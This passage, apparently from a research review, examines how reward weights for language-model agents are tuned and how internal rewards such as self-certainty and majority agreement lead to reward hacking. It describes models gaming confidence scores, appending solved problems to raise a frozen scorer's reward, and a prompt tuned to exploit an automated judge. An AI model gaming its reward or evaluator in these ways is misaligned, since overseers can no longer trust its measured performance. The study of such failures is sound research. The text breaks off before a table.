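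By contrast, a penalty for distance from trusted weights can move the best point inside the range, because the penalised score need not be convex. Suppose the designers trust w = 0.8 and subtract λ·(w − 0.8)² from the score. With λ = 1, the best point is w = 0.9, which gives policy A. With λ = 0.2, the penalty is too weak and the best point is w = 0 again. The designers no longer choose the weights directly, but they still have to choose λ.

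### Judging new weights by the old ones

Theoretical work on agents that can rewrite their own goals contains a close parallel. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) calls an agent "hedonistic" if it values a future by the utility function it will have then. Such an agent can gain by adopting a goal that is easy to satisfy. Other agents in the paper value the future by their current utility function, so changing goals does not in itself benefit them. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) similarly concludes that an agent that evaluates changes by its current utility function will not choose to modify that function.

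A self-scored search has the hedonistic form because it scores each candidate by the candidate's own weights. It could instead score every candidate by the weights from the previous round. If those weights were 0.9 on accuracy and 0.1 on self-consistency, policy C would score 0.458 and policy A 0.78, so the search would reject the move to w = 0.

The drawback is that this search might find little to improve. If inner training were perfect, no new weights could produce a policy that scored higher under the original weights. Other weights may still guide the agent to a better policy when training is imperfect, which is the usual reason for tuning a reward. Either way, the result is limited by how good the designers' original weights were.

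### A fixed blend of accuracy and self-consistency

Now suppose the outer score is a fixed blend, half accuracy and half self-consistency. Changing the reward weights no longer raises the score directly, because the blend doesn't depend on them. The three policies score 0.70, 0.775 and 0.69, so the search selects weights that produce B, which is 10 percentage points less accurate than A and 25 points more self-consistent.

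The search is working correctly here. A blend of equal halves treats one point of accuracy as worth one point of self-consistency, so the search selects B, which gains 2.5 points of self-consistency over A for each point of accuracy it loses. A and B would tie if accuracy made up 71 per cent of the blend, and the search would select C if that share fell below 30 per cent.

Designers may include self-consistency in the outer score only because they expect it to go together with accuracy. Even if they never meant to trade one for the other, the blended score still sets how much lost accuracy a gain in consistency can offset. If consistency matters only as a sign of accuracy, it belongs in the reward for inner training, not in the outer score.

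### When external feedback is late or missing

An agent that runs for months may have to evaluate new weights before it knows how its work turned out, but its confidence and self-consistency are available at once. *Meta-Thinking in LLMs via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2025) describes internal rewards as a substitute for external ones that are sparse, delayed or unhelpful. The survey combines the two in a weighted sum R, with weight λ on the external reward and 1−λ on the internal one. This is a sensible way to guide inner training between rare external results, but an outer score built the same way is vulnerable to gaps in the data.

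Suppose a system uses the blend of equal halves and counts every missing outcome as zero. If only 40 per cent of outcomes have arrived, measured accuracy is 40 per cent of the true figure. The scores become 0.46 for A, 0.565 for B and 0.57 for C, so C wins although nobody changed the blend. C overtakes B when the share of known outcomes falls below about 43 per cent. If no outcomes have arrived, every candidate has the same external score, and any positive weight on self-consistency makes C win.

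Leaving out the missing cases avoids this bias if the outcomes known early are typical of the rest, but it also leaves less data. With 20 checked answers and a true accuracy of 0.80, the measured accuracy has a standard error of 0.09, almost as large as the gap between A and B. The system can measure self-consistency on every question it answers, so the difference in self-consistency shows up clearly, while the difference in accuracy may be hard to distinguish from noise.

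Normalisation can remove the external signal from the search's score even when every outcome is known. The survey by Bilal and colleagues describes a common step for stabilising training, which subtracts the batch average from each external reward and divides by the standard deviation. The normalised rewards in a batch then average zero, whether the model got most answers right or wrong. This does no harm in training, which uses only the differences between answers. The survey does not describe any search for λ, but if engineers added one and used the average recorded R as its score, the external rewards would contribute nothing to that score. The search would then push λ to zero if the internal reward were positive.

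Bilal and colleagues also warn that internal rewards can encourage empty behaviour. For example, an agent that earns points for correcting itself could insert meaningless mistakes and then correct them. They report no experiment on this risk.

### What happens to a goal with zero weight?

A corner solution keeps only one part of a reward that had several. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses the harm from such omissions. In its model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and gives a robot a proxy objective that covers fewer than L. Resources are limited, so the robot cannot keep raising every attribute for ever.

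Their first theorem is that if a robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its lowest possible value in that state. If one of them were higher, the robot could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy includes.

One of their examples is a recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The person's utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. An even split gives each attribute 5, for a total utility of 20. If the proxy is the sum of revenue and engagement quality, and no attribute can fall below zero, optimising the proxy leaves those two at about 7.1 each and the others at zero, for a total utility of about 14.1.

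A second theorem gives the conditions under which utility eventually falls below any given level. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Accuracy cannot fall below zero, so this unlimited loss does not apply to the question-answering agent. Accuracy also need not reach its minimum. Policy C is still right 40 per cent of the time, because giving up more accuracy would not make it more consistent. When accuracy and self-consistency improve together, as they often do, the trade-off that the theorems depend on is absent.

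The model also gives a reason to update a proxy over time. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained from a small increase, divided by the resources it uses. If the person keeps switching the proxy to the attributes with the highest sensitivity, utility rises, as long as the robot wastes no resources and does not change the world too much between updates. When attributes have diminishing returns, the updates tend to favour attributes the robot has neglected.

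A self-tuning system also updates its reward, but a self-scored search has no information about what people value. It moves weight towards the part of the reward with the highest return, which may be the part that least needs more weight, so frequent updates alone are not a safeguard.

### Can any mixture of signals be safe?

Keeping some weight on accuracy avoids the complete omission in that model. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask a stricter question: when is it impossible for a proxy to improve while the true reward gets worse? They call two reward functions hackable on a set of policies if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

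J1(π) < J1(π′) and J2(π) > J2(π′)

A proxy reward is unhackable if it never ranks a worse result strictly above a better one. In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which the owner values equally. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic and bedroom is unhackable. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together. Whether a weight can safely be zero therefore depends on what the remaining weights cover.

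In the three-policy example, weights of 0.9 on accuracy and 0.1 on self-consistency rank the policies A, B, C, the same order as accuracy does, so the weighted reward is unhackable on these three policies. But suppose the agent could also mix policies, using C for a randomly chosen 24 per cent of questions and A for the rest. Switching from this mixture to B would lower accuracy from 0.704 to 0.700 but raise the weighted reward from 0.703 to 0.715.

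Skalse and colleagues prove that two rewards are nearly always hackable once policies can choose actions at random. If the set of policies includes all small variations around some policy, raising one reward can lower the other unless both rank every policy identically or one gives every policy the same value. This is because a policy's return is linear in how often it takes each action in each state, and two linear functions that slope in different directions always rank some pair of nearby points in opposite orders. Restricting the set to policies that are nearly optimal or nearly deterministic does not remove the problem.

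For a finite set of policies, there is an unhackable proxy that ranks the policies differently from the true reward, provided the policies' visit counts do not all lie on one line. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) added this condition as a correction. The result does not guarantee that the proxy being used is unhackable.

In the mixed-policy example, accuracy falls by only 0.4 percentage points, and training may never move from the mixture to B. Skalse and colleagues stress that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking, and they call their own definition arguably too strict. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) rejects the definition as clearly too restrictive. In earlier experiments that Skalse and colleagues cite, training on hand-made proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. The theorem rules out a general guarantee that some mixture of accuracy and confidence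 is safe for every policy, but it does not show that a small weight on confidence causes much damage.

### Can thirty trials do much harm?

An outer search often has only a few dozen trials, whereas inner training may make thousands of updates. One could argue that such a short search applies too little pressure to exploit a flawed score, because it conveys little information. Choosing the winner from a fixed list of 30 candidates conveys at most log₂ 30 ≈ 4.9 bits. Bayesian optimisation can convey somewhat more, because earlier scores also influence which candidates it tries, but this is still little compared with what a model can learn during training.

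Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, provides a way to examine this. The paper compares reward hacking through three routes: updating a model's parameters, selecting among its outputs, and revising its prompts. For selection, it uses a bound on how far the selected outputs can move from the original distribution. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Selecting the best of n independent samples moves the distribution by at most

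log n − (n−1)/n

For n = 30 this is 2.4 in natural units, or 3.5 bits.

A numerical example in the paper shows that a small distance does not guarantee a small loss. A model has five possible outputs, each with a known probability, a true value and a score from a flawed evaluator. Without selection, the average true value is 0.31. When the evaluator overrates an output that occurs once in 200 samples, selecting from larger samples first raises the true value to a peak of 0.68, then lowers it as the overrated output appears more often. Wahi's formula gives about 0.50 for the best of 30 samples.

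A different evaluator overrates an output that the model produces half the time and whose true value is zero. The highest-scoring of 30 samples is then almost always that output, so the true value falls almost to zero. A few bits of selection are enough to cause this when the overrated output is common. These are exact calculations on invented distributions, so they do not show how often real evaluators make such errors.

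Wahi also cites a production system in which a short piece of text led a capable model to exploit an automated judge's weakness. After the prompt was revised to imitate the judge's vocabulary, the pass rate for the system's explanations rose from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent, but its precision in identifying defects stayed the same.

When reward weights are tuned, inner training updates each policy's parameters and the outer search selects among the trained policies. The bound limits only how far selection can move from the trained policies that the search samples, and those may already be far from the starting policy. Wahi makes the same point about systems that revise a prompt and then select among the outputs.

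For the three-policy agent, the choice between w = 1 and w = 0 conveys only one bit, but it determines whether training produces an agent that is right 80 per cent of the time or 40 per cent. A short search therefore gives some protection against rare errors in the outer score, but very little against a score that openly rewards the wrong thing.

### Learned loss weights in multi-task learning

Computer-vision researchers meet a similar problem when they train one network on several tasks. Each task has its own loss L_i, and training minimises a weighted sum of these losses. If training could also adjust the weights, it would set them all to zero and the network would learn nothing. Requiring the weights to sum to 1 rules this out, but training would then put all the weight on the task with the smallest loss.

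*Multi-Task Learning Using Uncertainty to Weigh Losses for Scene Geometry and Semantics* (2017) takes its weights from uncertainty. The usual derivation of this approach treats the errors on task i as normally distributed with an adjustable standard deviation σ_i. The formula for the normal distribution then gives a total loss of

Σ_i [L_i/(2σ_i²) + log σ_i]

A larger σ_i reduces the weight on task i but increases the added term log σ_i, so the network can't minimise the total loss by shrinking every weight towards zero. For a fixed task loss L_i, the total is lowest when σ_i² = L_i, which makes the weight 1/(2L_i).

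The added term prevents the trivial solution, but easy tasks still get more weight. A task with a loss of 0.04 gets a weight of 12.5, and one with a loss of 0.25 gets a weight of 2. This may be reasonable if a high loss means that the data are noisy, but it is less so if the task is merely hard and important, as accuracy often is.

### The circular reward in MEMTIER

Sidik and Rokach (2026), in *MEMTIER*, report a related fault in a working memory system for AI agents that run for days. To find relevant memories, MEMTIER ranks stored entries by a weighted sum of signals, including keyword match, age and a record of how useful each entry has been. Sidik and Rokach used reinforcement learning to adjust the weights. These are retrieval weights, not reward weights, and they affect what the agent remembers.

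At first, the reward for this learning came from the usefulness record, which was also one of the signals whose weight was being adjusted. The record estimated from word overlap which entries had contributed to an answer. Sidik and Rokach call this a "circular reward trap" because the system was optimising one proxy derived from another, with no check against the truth.

However, the weights did not drift towards the usefulness record, and after 15 episodes they had not moved at all. The record was nearly the same for every entry, so every episode earned about the same reward and the learning algorithm had no differences to learn from. The experiment therefore provides no evidence about where a circular reward would lead if it varied.

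Sidik and Rokach then replaced it with an external reward, +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. After training on 100 questions, the weights had shifted by up to 0.033, away from the usefulness record and toward keyword match. Accuracy on the full set of 500 questions stayed at 0.382. The new reward gave the learning algorithm something real to follow, but the keyword score was 5 to 10 times larger than the other signals, so such small shifts in the weights could not change which memories ranked highest.

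## Does accuracy actually fall when internal signals carry the weight?

Accuracy usually falls, but often rises first. Several research groups have trained language models with confidence or agreement as the only reward, as a search would if it moved all the weight to an internal signal. In most of these experiments, accuracy rose for a while and then fell, to zero in the worst runs, while the internal signal kept rising.

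The researchers set the weights by hand, so these experiments show how putting the weight on an internal signal affects accuracy, but not whether an automatic search would put it there. The models are also small, at 14 billion parameters or fewer, and most of the training problems are mathematical.

### Self-certainty as the only reward

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, introduced Intuitor, a method that rewards a model for a kind of confidence called self-certainty. Let U be the uniform distribution, which gives each of the V tokens in the vocabulary the same probability. The self-certainty of a response with T tokens is

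(1/T)·Σ_t KL(U ‖ p_t) = −(1/(T·V))·Σ_t Σ_j log(V·p_t(j))

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and p_t(j) is the probability of token j at step t. The score is zero if the model finds every token equally likely, and it grows as the unlikely tokens become less likely. With a vocabulary of four tokens, probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 score 0.43, while 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 score 2.08.

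Self-certainty, unlike negative entropy, has no upper limit, and it averages about 60 in one of the runs described below. If a self-scored search combined it with accuracy without rescaling, the search would therefore put all the weight on self-certainty.

Intuitor uses a common training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). GRPO samples several responses to each question, standardises their rewards within that group, and makes the responses with above-average rewards more likely. Intuitor replaces the reward for a correct answer with self-certainty and changes nothing else in the algorithm.

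Zhao and colleagues trained two base models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. (A base model has learned to predict text but not yet to follow instructions.) The training data were 7,500 competition problems from a dataset called MATH, and each run made 58 updates, about one pass through the data. For comparison, they ran the same algorithm with an answer key. These are the accuracies on MATH and on GSM8K, a set of school word problems:

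| Model and test | Untrained | Certainty, update 10 | Answer key, update 10 | Certainty, end | Answer key, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 0.2% | 15.2% | 8.1% | 71.1% | 74.7% |
| 1.5B, MATH | 9.0% | 36.8% | 29.6% | 53.0% | 56.0% |
| 3B, GSM8K | 67.3% | 81.1% | 75.8% | 79.2% | 82.6% |
| 3B, MATH | 54.4% | 61.8% | 59.6% | 61.2% | 63.6% |

Training on self-certainty alone came within four percentage points of training on correct answers. It also transferred better to programming. On LiveCodeBench, a set of coding problems, training on self-certainty raised the 3B model's score from 9.3 to 15.3 per cent, while training on correct answers lowered it to 8.5 per cent. The method also raised a 14B model's accuracy on MATH from 67.4 to 77.0 per cent, with a lower learning rate, a simpler prompt and more samples per question.

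In the table, the 3B model trained on self-certainty made all its gains in the first 10 updates and then declined slightly, while the one trained with the answer key kept improving. These declines are small enough to be noise, but larger ones have occurred in longer runs.

### Pushing harder on certainty

Intuitor uses certainty only to decide which sampled responses to reinforce. In one ablation, Zhao and colleagues instead trained the model directly to raise its certainty, using negative self-certainty as the loss. Accuracy rose at first, which suggests that certainty carries some useful information, but the model later collapsed.

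Another ablation changed which model scores certainty. In ordinary Intuitor, the model being trained scores its own certainty. When a frozen copy of the original model did the scoring instead, the trained model began, after about 100 updates, to append a second, already solved problem to its answers. This raised the certainty score but made responses much longer and ruined accuracy.

Training stayed stable when the current model did the scoring, and Zhao and colleagues concluded that a reward that changes with the policy prevents this kind of exploitation. That may be true of this particular loophole, but the longer runs show that it is not true in general.

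### What longer runs found

In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained three Qwen base models on the same MATH problems and tried three internal signals: self-certainty, negative entropy, and the average log-probability of the tokens in the response. Accuracy generally rose for about 20 updates and then declined, eventually below that of the untrained model. Some combinations of model and signal broke down abruptly, and responses became very short.

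Agreement between answers follows the same pattern. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k, a larger set of mathematics problems, and rewarded each response that matched the most common answer. On three sets of competition problems, this at first did as well as training with an answer key, or better. With more training, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. (*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, by Shafayat and colleagues in 2025, had already examined reward hacking under majority voting.)

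He and colleagues checked whether poor settings were to blame by varying the sampling temperature, the batch size, the penalty for drifting from the original model and the number of samples per question for five internal rewards. Nearly every setting still led to decline. Even with the most stable choices combined, the model collapsed after about 1,000 updates, or roughly four passes through the data.

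*Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports the steepest falls in accuracy. In a 115-update run of Intuitor on Qwen3-1.7B, average self-certainty rose from 55.0 to 61.5 between updates 30 and 80, while accuracy on MATH fell from 73.4 per cent to zero. Accuracy also reached zero on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. But in another of the paper's comparisons, Intuitor's accuracy fell only from 69.7 to 62.7 per cent.

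In one of their examples of this failure, the question asks for the sum of the proper divisors (the divisors smaller than the number itself) of the sum of the proper divisors of 284. The proper divisors of 284 add up to 220, and those of 220 add up to 284, so the answer is 284. After 20 updates the model got this right, with a self-certainty of 93.7. After 115 updates it computed that 284 divided by 2 is 142 but left 142 out of its list of divisors. It then checked the faulty list repeatedly and gave a wrong answer, with a higher self-certainty of 101.6.

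The studies disagree about when the fall begins. Zhang and colleagues put it at about 20 updates, while the most stable setup that He and colleagues found lasted for hundreds of updates. Zhao and colleagues trained the 3B model for a second pass through the data and its accuracy stayed near its peak, but Zhang and colleagues saw the same model decline on the same problems. The two teams used similar but not identical settings, and nobody has reconciled their results. A fall is likely in a long enough run, but these studies give no reliable way to predict when it will begin.

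### How a model becomes more confident without being right

The form of the collapse depends on how confidence is calculated. He and colleagues tested several rewards, including the probability of the whole response, which is the product of its token probabilities. If each token has a probability of 0.99, a 100-token response has a probability of 0.37 and a 10-token response has a probability of 0.90. Under this reward, the model's answers became too short.

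Rewards based on average entropy had the opposite effect. Repeated text is easy to predict, so a model can lower its average entropy by repeating itself, and the responses became repetitive. In an extreme case, Zhao and colleagues' 1.5B model printed the same character for every question after a few updates on negative entropy. Self-certainty and majority voting declined most slowly in the comparison by He and colleagues, and neither collapsed within one pass through the data.

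Lu and colleagues tested two simple remedies on Qwen3-1.7B, with one run each. The first discarded some of the responses at random, so that fewer of them reinforced the wrong preferences. Final accuracy was 0 per cent with a tenth of the responses discarded, 3.1 per cent with a fifth and 15.1 per cent with two fifths, so discarding more responses reduced the fall but did not prevent it. The second gave a reward of 1 to the two most certain responses out of eight and 0 to the rest, which prevents one extreme score from dominating. Accuracy in this run reached 75.9 per cent at update 20 but ended at 6.1 per cent.

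### Why accuracy rises first

Part of the early gain has little to do with reasoning. Zhang and colleagues sorted the 3B model's responses to about 500 MATH problems by whether the answer was right and whether it was in the required format, since graders usually count only answers that are both:

| Updates | Right and in the required format | Right in any format |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 289 |
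| 40 | 261 | 261 |

(For update 40 the paper's own total is 235 right answers. That is the number of wrong answers in its breakdown, so the two totals seem to have been swapped.)

The measured improvement in the first 20 updates came entirely from formatting. The untrained model often kept writing until it ran out of space, and training on confidence made it finish. The number of right answers did not rise, and it fell after update 20. Zhang and colleagues link the decline to words such as "but" and "wait", which mark a change of direction in the reasoning. A model is usually uncertain at these points, so rewarding certainty makes such words rarer. In the 3B model, their frequency fell from 0.007 to 0.003 over 40 updates. This helps if the model was changing direction needlessly, but does harm if it needs to correct its mistakes. The counts fit this explanation but do not prove that losing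 these words caused the errors.

A second reason is what He and colleagues call sharpening. Suppose a model gives its most common answer to some question with probability p, and training rewards that answer with 1 and every other answer with 0. If β is the strength of the penalty for drift, the best policy gives the common answer a probability of

p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

With β = 1, a probability of 0.40 becomes 0.64. If another round starts from the new policy, the probability rises to 0.83, and a third round raises it to 0.93. Real training moves only part of the way each time, but He and colleagues prove that the probability approaches 1 as long as the most common answer stays the same and each update makes it more likely.

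The formula does not depend on whether the answer is right. If the most common answer is right, a model that was correct 40 per cent of the time becomes correct nearly always, but if it is wrong, the model loses the correct answers it used to give. He and colleagues checked this by training on 25 single problems with an entropy-based reward. The model's answer changed between right and wrong on only three problems, and on the other 22 the model became surer of the answer it already preferred.

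Most models are right more often by majority vote than on a single attempt, so sharpening should raise accuracy overall. Taken alone, though, it predicts that accuracy will rise to the level of the original majority vote and stay there. The later fall needs another cause. One candidate is that training on one question changes the answers to others. He and colleagues did observe such an influence, and in their case it was helpful: training on six problems, for which the rewarded answer was mostly wrong, still turned two unseen problems from wrong to right. (They tested only two, and both had also turned right when trained on directly, so they were favourable cases.)

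A small model by Lu and colleagues shows how a single reward can make accuracy rise and then fall. A policy has three possible responses to one question: a hesitant wrong one with certainty level 0, a right one with level 1, and a very confident wrong one with level 2. Their starting probabilities are 0.80, 0.19 and 0.01. Training multiplies each of these by e^(level·θ), where θ grows as training continues, and rescales the results to sum to 1.

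| θ | Hesitant and wrong | Right | Confident and wrong | Average certainty level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.05 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.20 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 1.37 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.73 | 1.71 |

At first the right response becomes more likely, because it is more certain than the most common alternative. The confident mistake's probability grows faster, but it starts so low that it makes little difference until θ is about 2. After that the mistake takes over, while average certainty keeps rising. The example proves that this can happen, but not that it does happen in a language model. If it does, a rise in accuracy early in the run doesn't show that the reward is safe.

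### Selecting which confidence to trust

Lu and colleagues designed a method, selective internal feedback, to delay or prevent the fall in accuracy. Their starting point was that a response may get a high average score because most of its tokens are trivially easy to predict, even if the model was guessing at the step that mattered.

Their method sorts the tokens of each response from most to least certain and averages their certainty over ten windows of 100 tokens, spread across the sorted list. One response beats another if it is more certain in at least eight of the ten windows. A response earns a reward of 1 if it beats at least three quarters of the other responses to the same question, and 0 otherwise. Training skips responses of fewer than 550 tokens and questions on which all the responses earn the same reward.

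They trained three models on MATH for 115 updates and tested them on 12 sets of mathematics and science questions. The average accuracies were:

| Model | Untrained | Intuitor, best checkpoint | Selective feedback, final | Majority voting, best checkpoint | Answer key, best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 24.68% | 24.91% | 26.17% | 27.07% | 27.55% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 24.02% | 34.48% | 39.19% | 35.56% | 36.09% |
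| Qwen3-1.7B | 39.18% | 43.46% | 45.29% | 43.72% | 43.81% |

The largest gain over Intuitor is 4.71 percentage points, on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. On the other two models, the gain is between one and two points. The comparison favours Intuitor, because it uses the final version of the selectively trained model but the best version from any point in Intuitor's run. Finding that best version required a validation set with known answers. Without those answers, someone might have kept the collapsed model from the end of the run.

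This is the best evidence that internal signals need not ruin a model, at least for 115 updates, but it does not show that the problem has gone away. The selectively trained model's accuracy on the training batches still fell from 75.2 per cent in the middle of the run to 71.1 per cent at the end. Lu and colleagues also trained for only one pass through the data, and evidence from He and colleagues suggests that a collapse can take four passes.

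### When does an internal signal help?

Whether accuracy falls depends heavily on the starting model. Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math, which had already been trained on a large amount of mathematics, kept improving throughout their training, while their other base models declined. Zhao and colleagues found that a Llama base model's accuracy stayed close to zero, since it produced almost no good responses for a certainty reward to reinforce. Even a strong starting model can get worse. Lu and colleagues saw some deterioration in all three of their models under Intuitor, including one from the Qwen2.5-Math family.

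A model also tends to improve only if it has room to become more confident. Zhang and colleagues blended the parameters of a base model with those of its instruction-tuned version in different proportions. The base model, with an entropy of 0.81, improved a lot. The instruction-tuned version, with an entropy of 0.38, hardly improved, and a blend at 0.44 did no better. However, Zhao and colleagues did get gains with an instruction-tuned model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which rose from 43.6 to 47.6 per cent on MATH.

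He and colleagues suggest using the number of updates before collapse to estimate how much a model would gain from reinforcement learning in general, since a model whose confidence goes with correctness should train for longer on an internal reward before collapsing. They also report that training on small sets of problems does not cause collapse, apparently because it changes the model only locally. This makes internal rewards more suitable for adapting a model to a few problems at hand than for training at scale.

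A lower learning rate also helps. When Zhao and colleagues trained a 7B model at a learning rate of 3×10⁻⁶, its performance rose briefly and then fell. The drop disappeared at 1×10⁻⁶.

What about mixing in an external signal? For a search over weights this matters most, since the search is free to choose a mixture. The simplest test is by Zhao and colleagues, who gave equal weight to self-certainty and correct answers:

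| Training of the 3B model | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty only | 79.2% | 61.2% |
| Equal mixture | 81.7% | 63.2% |
| Answer key only | 83.6% | 63.6% |
| Answer key for two passes | 83.4% | 64.4% |
| Self-certainty for one pass, then answer key for one | 83.8% | 67.2% |

The mixture scored between its two component rewards, so putting half the weight on certainty lowered accuracy only slightly. The sequence did better than either component, perhaps because a model that has learned to give clear, confident answers is easier to correct afterwards. These look like single runs, so a gap of 0.4 points on MATH is not meaningful. The sequence's gain of 2.8 points is more interesting, but it also needs to be replicated.

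Ma, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Less Data Approximates More*, have a more elaborate mixture called HyTuning. It combines the self-certainty reward with training on verified worked solutions, which the model learns to imitate. The external part is therefore a set of examples and not a reward. HyTuning sets the balance between the two automatically. It measures how far each step of the model's reasoning raises the probability of its final answer, counts falls as zero, and averages the result over the steps. If that average is P, self-certainty gets a weight of

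α·(1 − e^(−τ·P))

and imitation gets the rest. The constant α, at most 1, caps the weight of the internal signal, and τ determines how quickly the weight approaches the cap. With α = 0.8 and τ = 1, for instance, the weight is 0 if the reasoning adds nothing to the model's confidence, and 0.51 if P = 1. Questions without a worked solution use self-certainty alone.

Results from Ma and colleagues suggest that an internal signal helps most when external checks are scarce. They trained the 3B Qwen2.5 model and tested it on three sets of cybersecurity questions and one of general knowledge. When only some of the training questions had verified solutions, HyTuning averaged 54.1 per cent, compared with 49.4 per cent for self-certainty alone, 47.8 per cent for imitation alone and 49.2 per cent for GRPO with an answer key. When every question had a solution, the benefit disappeared, with HyTuning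 scoring 56.7 per cent and GRPO with an answer key 57.0 per cent.

The result favours mixtures, but HyTuning's weight is computed from the model's confidence. Ma and colleagues asked four experts to judge the reasoning, and found that badly supported conclusions were concentrated where P was low. A high P was not a reliable sign of good reasoning. If a model's reasoning steps made it increasingly confident in a wrong answer, self-certainty would still get a high weight. The cap and the supply of verified solutions protect HyTuning, but a search that was free to change α could remove the cap.

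### What a search sees if it looks early

Searches over reward weights tend to use short trials because full training runs are expensive. Koo and colleagues trained on 80 samples per trial, and the method that Dierkes and colleagues used drops weak candidates before they finish training. The rise-then-fall pattern makes both practices risky, even when the search scores candidates on accuracy alone.

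Suppose a search had to choose between putting all the weight on self-certainty and putting it all on correct answers. In the first table in this section, self-certainty is ahead in all four comparisons after 10 updates, by 2 to 7 percentage points, but behind in all four after 58. A search that stopped weak candidates at update 10 would have discarded the better reward, even with an outer score that measured exactly the right thing.

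Checking accuracy somewhat later in training does not fully solve the problem, because accuracy can fall suddenly. In the run where Lu and colleagues rewarded the two most certain responses, it fell from 64.7 per cent at update 60 to 21.8 per cent at update 80. The safest approach is to make each trial as long as the training that will follow, but this may be too expensive for a large model.

A further difficulty with a self-tuning system is that each round starts from the policy the previous round produced. Ten rounds of 20 updates add up to 200 updates on the internal signal, although no single trial ran for more than 20.

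## How sensitive are results to the weights, and how reliably can a search find good ones?

Results often stay the same over a wide range of reward weights and then change sharply. For the agent with three policies, with weight w on accuracy and 1−w on self-consistency, inner training switches from policy C to B at w ≈ 0.30 and from B to A at w ≈ 0.71 as w rises. Designers could lower w from 0.95 to 0.75 in small steps and get 80 per cent accuracy every time. Lowering it from 0.72 to 0.71 would then reduce accuracy by 10 percentage points, and lowering it from 0.31 to 0.30 would reduce accuracy by 30.

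A wide plateau makes a search easier because many trials will land on it. But if a sweep stays on one plateau, results will look insensitive to the weights even if they change sharply outside it.

### Where the jumps come from

Suppose one policy is more accurate than another by Δa and less self-consistent by Δs. The two earn the same reward when

w·Δa = (1−w)·Δs, which gives w = Δs/(Δa + Δs)

The switching point is 0.25/0.35 ≈ 0.71 for A and B, and 0.13/0.43 ≈ 0.30 for B and C. If one policy is better on both signals, there is no switching point, and that policy scores higher under any mixture of positive weights. So the weights affect the choice between two policies only when each policy is better on a different signal.

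Further training can move the switching points. If it raised B's self-consistency from 0.85 to 0.90, A and B would tie at w = 0.75, and a weight of 0.73 would produce B instead of A. A search scored on accuracy doesn't reveal this risk, because every weight above 0.71 currently gets the same score. A weight near the middle of that range, such as 0.85, is safer than one near its edge.

In real training, the switch from one policy to another is also less sharp. At w = 0.71, the rewards of A and B differ by less than 0.002, so the random seed may determine which policy training produces. A real system can also reach far more than three policies, which may break one large jump into many small steps.

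### Two sweeps that found little effect

Results seem fairly insensitive to the reward weights when a language model is trained to use tools. In *MENTOR*, Choi, Song and colleagues (2025) trained small models to use software tools, with a much larger model as the teacher. Their reward has three parts, each worth 1 or 0. The first is 1 if the final answer matches the teacher's, on problems that the teacher got right. The second is 1 if the small model used the same set of tools as the teacher, in any order, and the third is 1 if every tool call ran without an error.

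They settled on weights of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, then changed one weight at a time and tried equal weights. The second column below shows the correctness weight as a share of the total.

| Weights (correctness, tool choice, valid calls) | Share of correctness | Mathematics | Function calling | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.3, 0.1 | 64% | 27.95 | 31.52 | 21.08 |
| 1.0, 0.3, 0.1 | 71% | 27.69 | 30.94 | 19.92 |
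| 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 | 56% | 26.84 | 30.75 | 20.22 |
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 | 78% | 27.32 | 30.51 | 20.04 |
| 0.7, 0.5, 0.1 | 54% | 27.31 | 31.02 | 20.54 |
| 0.7, 0.3, 0 | 70% | 26.97 | 30.18 | 18.62 |
| 0.7, 0.3, 0.3 | 54% | 27.51 | 31.08 | 20.86 |
| Equal | 33% | 27.06 | 30.74 | 20.41 |

Mathematics scores vary by only 1.11 points as correctness's share of the total weight ranges from a third to more than three quarters. Scores vary more on tasks with tools that the model never saw in training, by 1.34 points for function calling and 2.46 for retrieval. The largest drop was in retrieval and came from giving no weight to valid calls. Choi and colleagues link this drop to more failed calls.

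Even these differences may be partly noise, because each setting had only one training run. The recommended weights scored 28.63 on mathematics in the paper's main comparison, which averages ten evaluation runs instead of three. That is 0.68 points higher than in the sweep, a difference of more than half the sweep's whole spread. A model rewarded only for correct answers scored 26.13 in the same comparison, so adding the two extra parts raised the score by about 2.5 points, while their exact weights mattered less.

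*LatentWeave* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also found a small effect, but its method is less closely related to reward tuning. While the model answers a question about an image, the method adjusts the model's hidden states, the numbers it computes on the way to each token, to try to raise a verifier's score. The verifier checks whether the reasoning is consistent, the answer is correct and complete, and the question was properly understood. The method leaves the model's parameters unchanged and doesn't use the weights to train a policy.

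These are the accuracies for four ways of weighting the checks:

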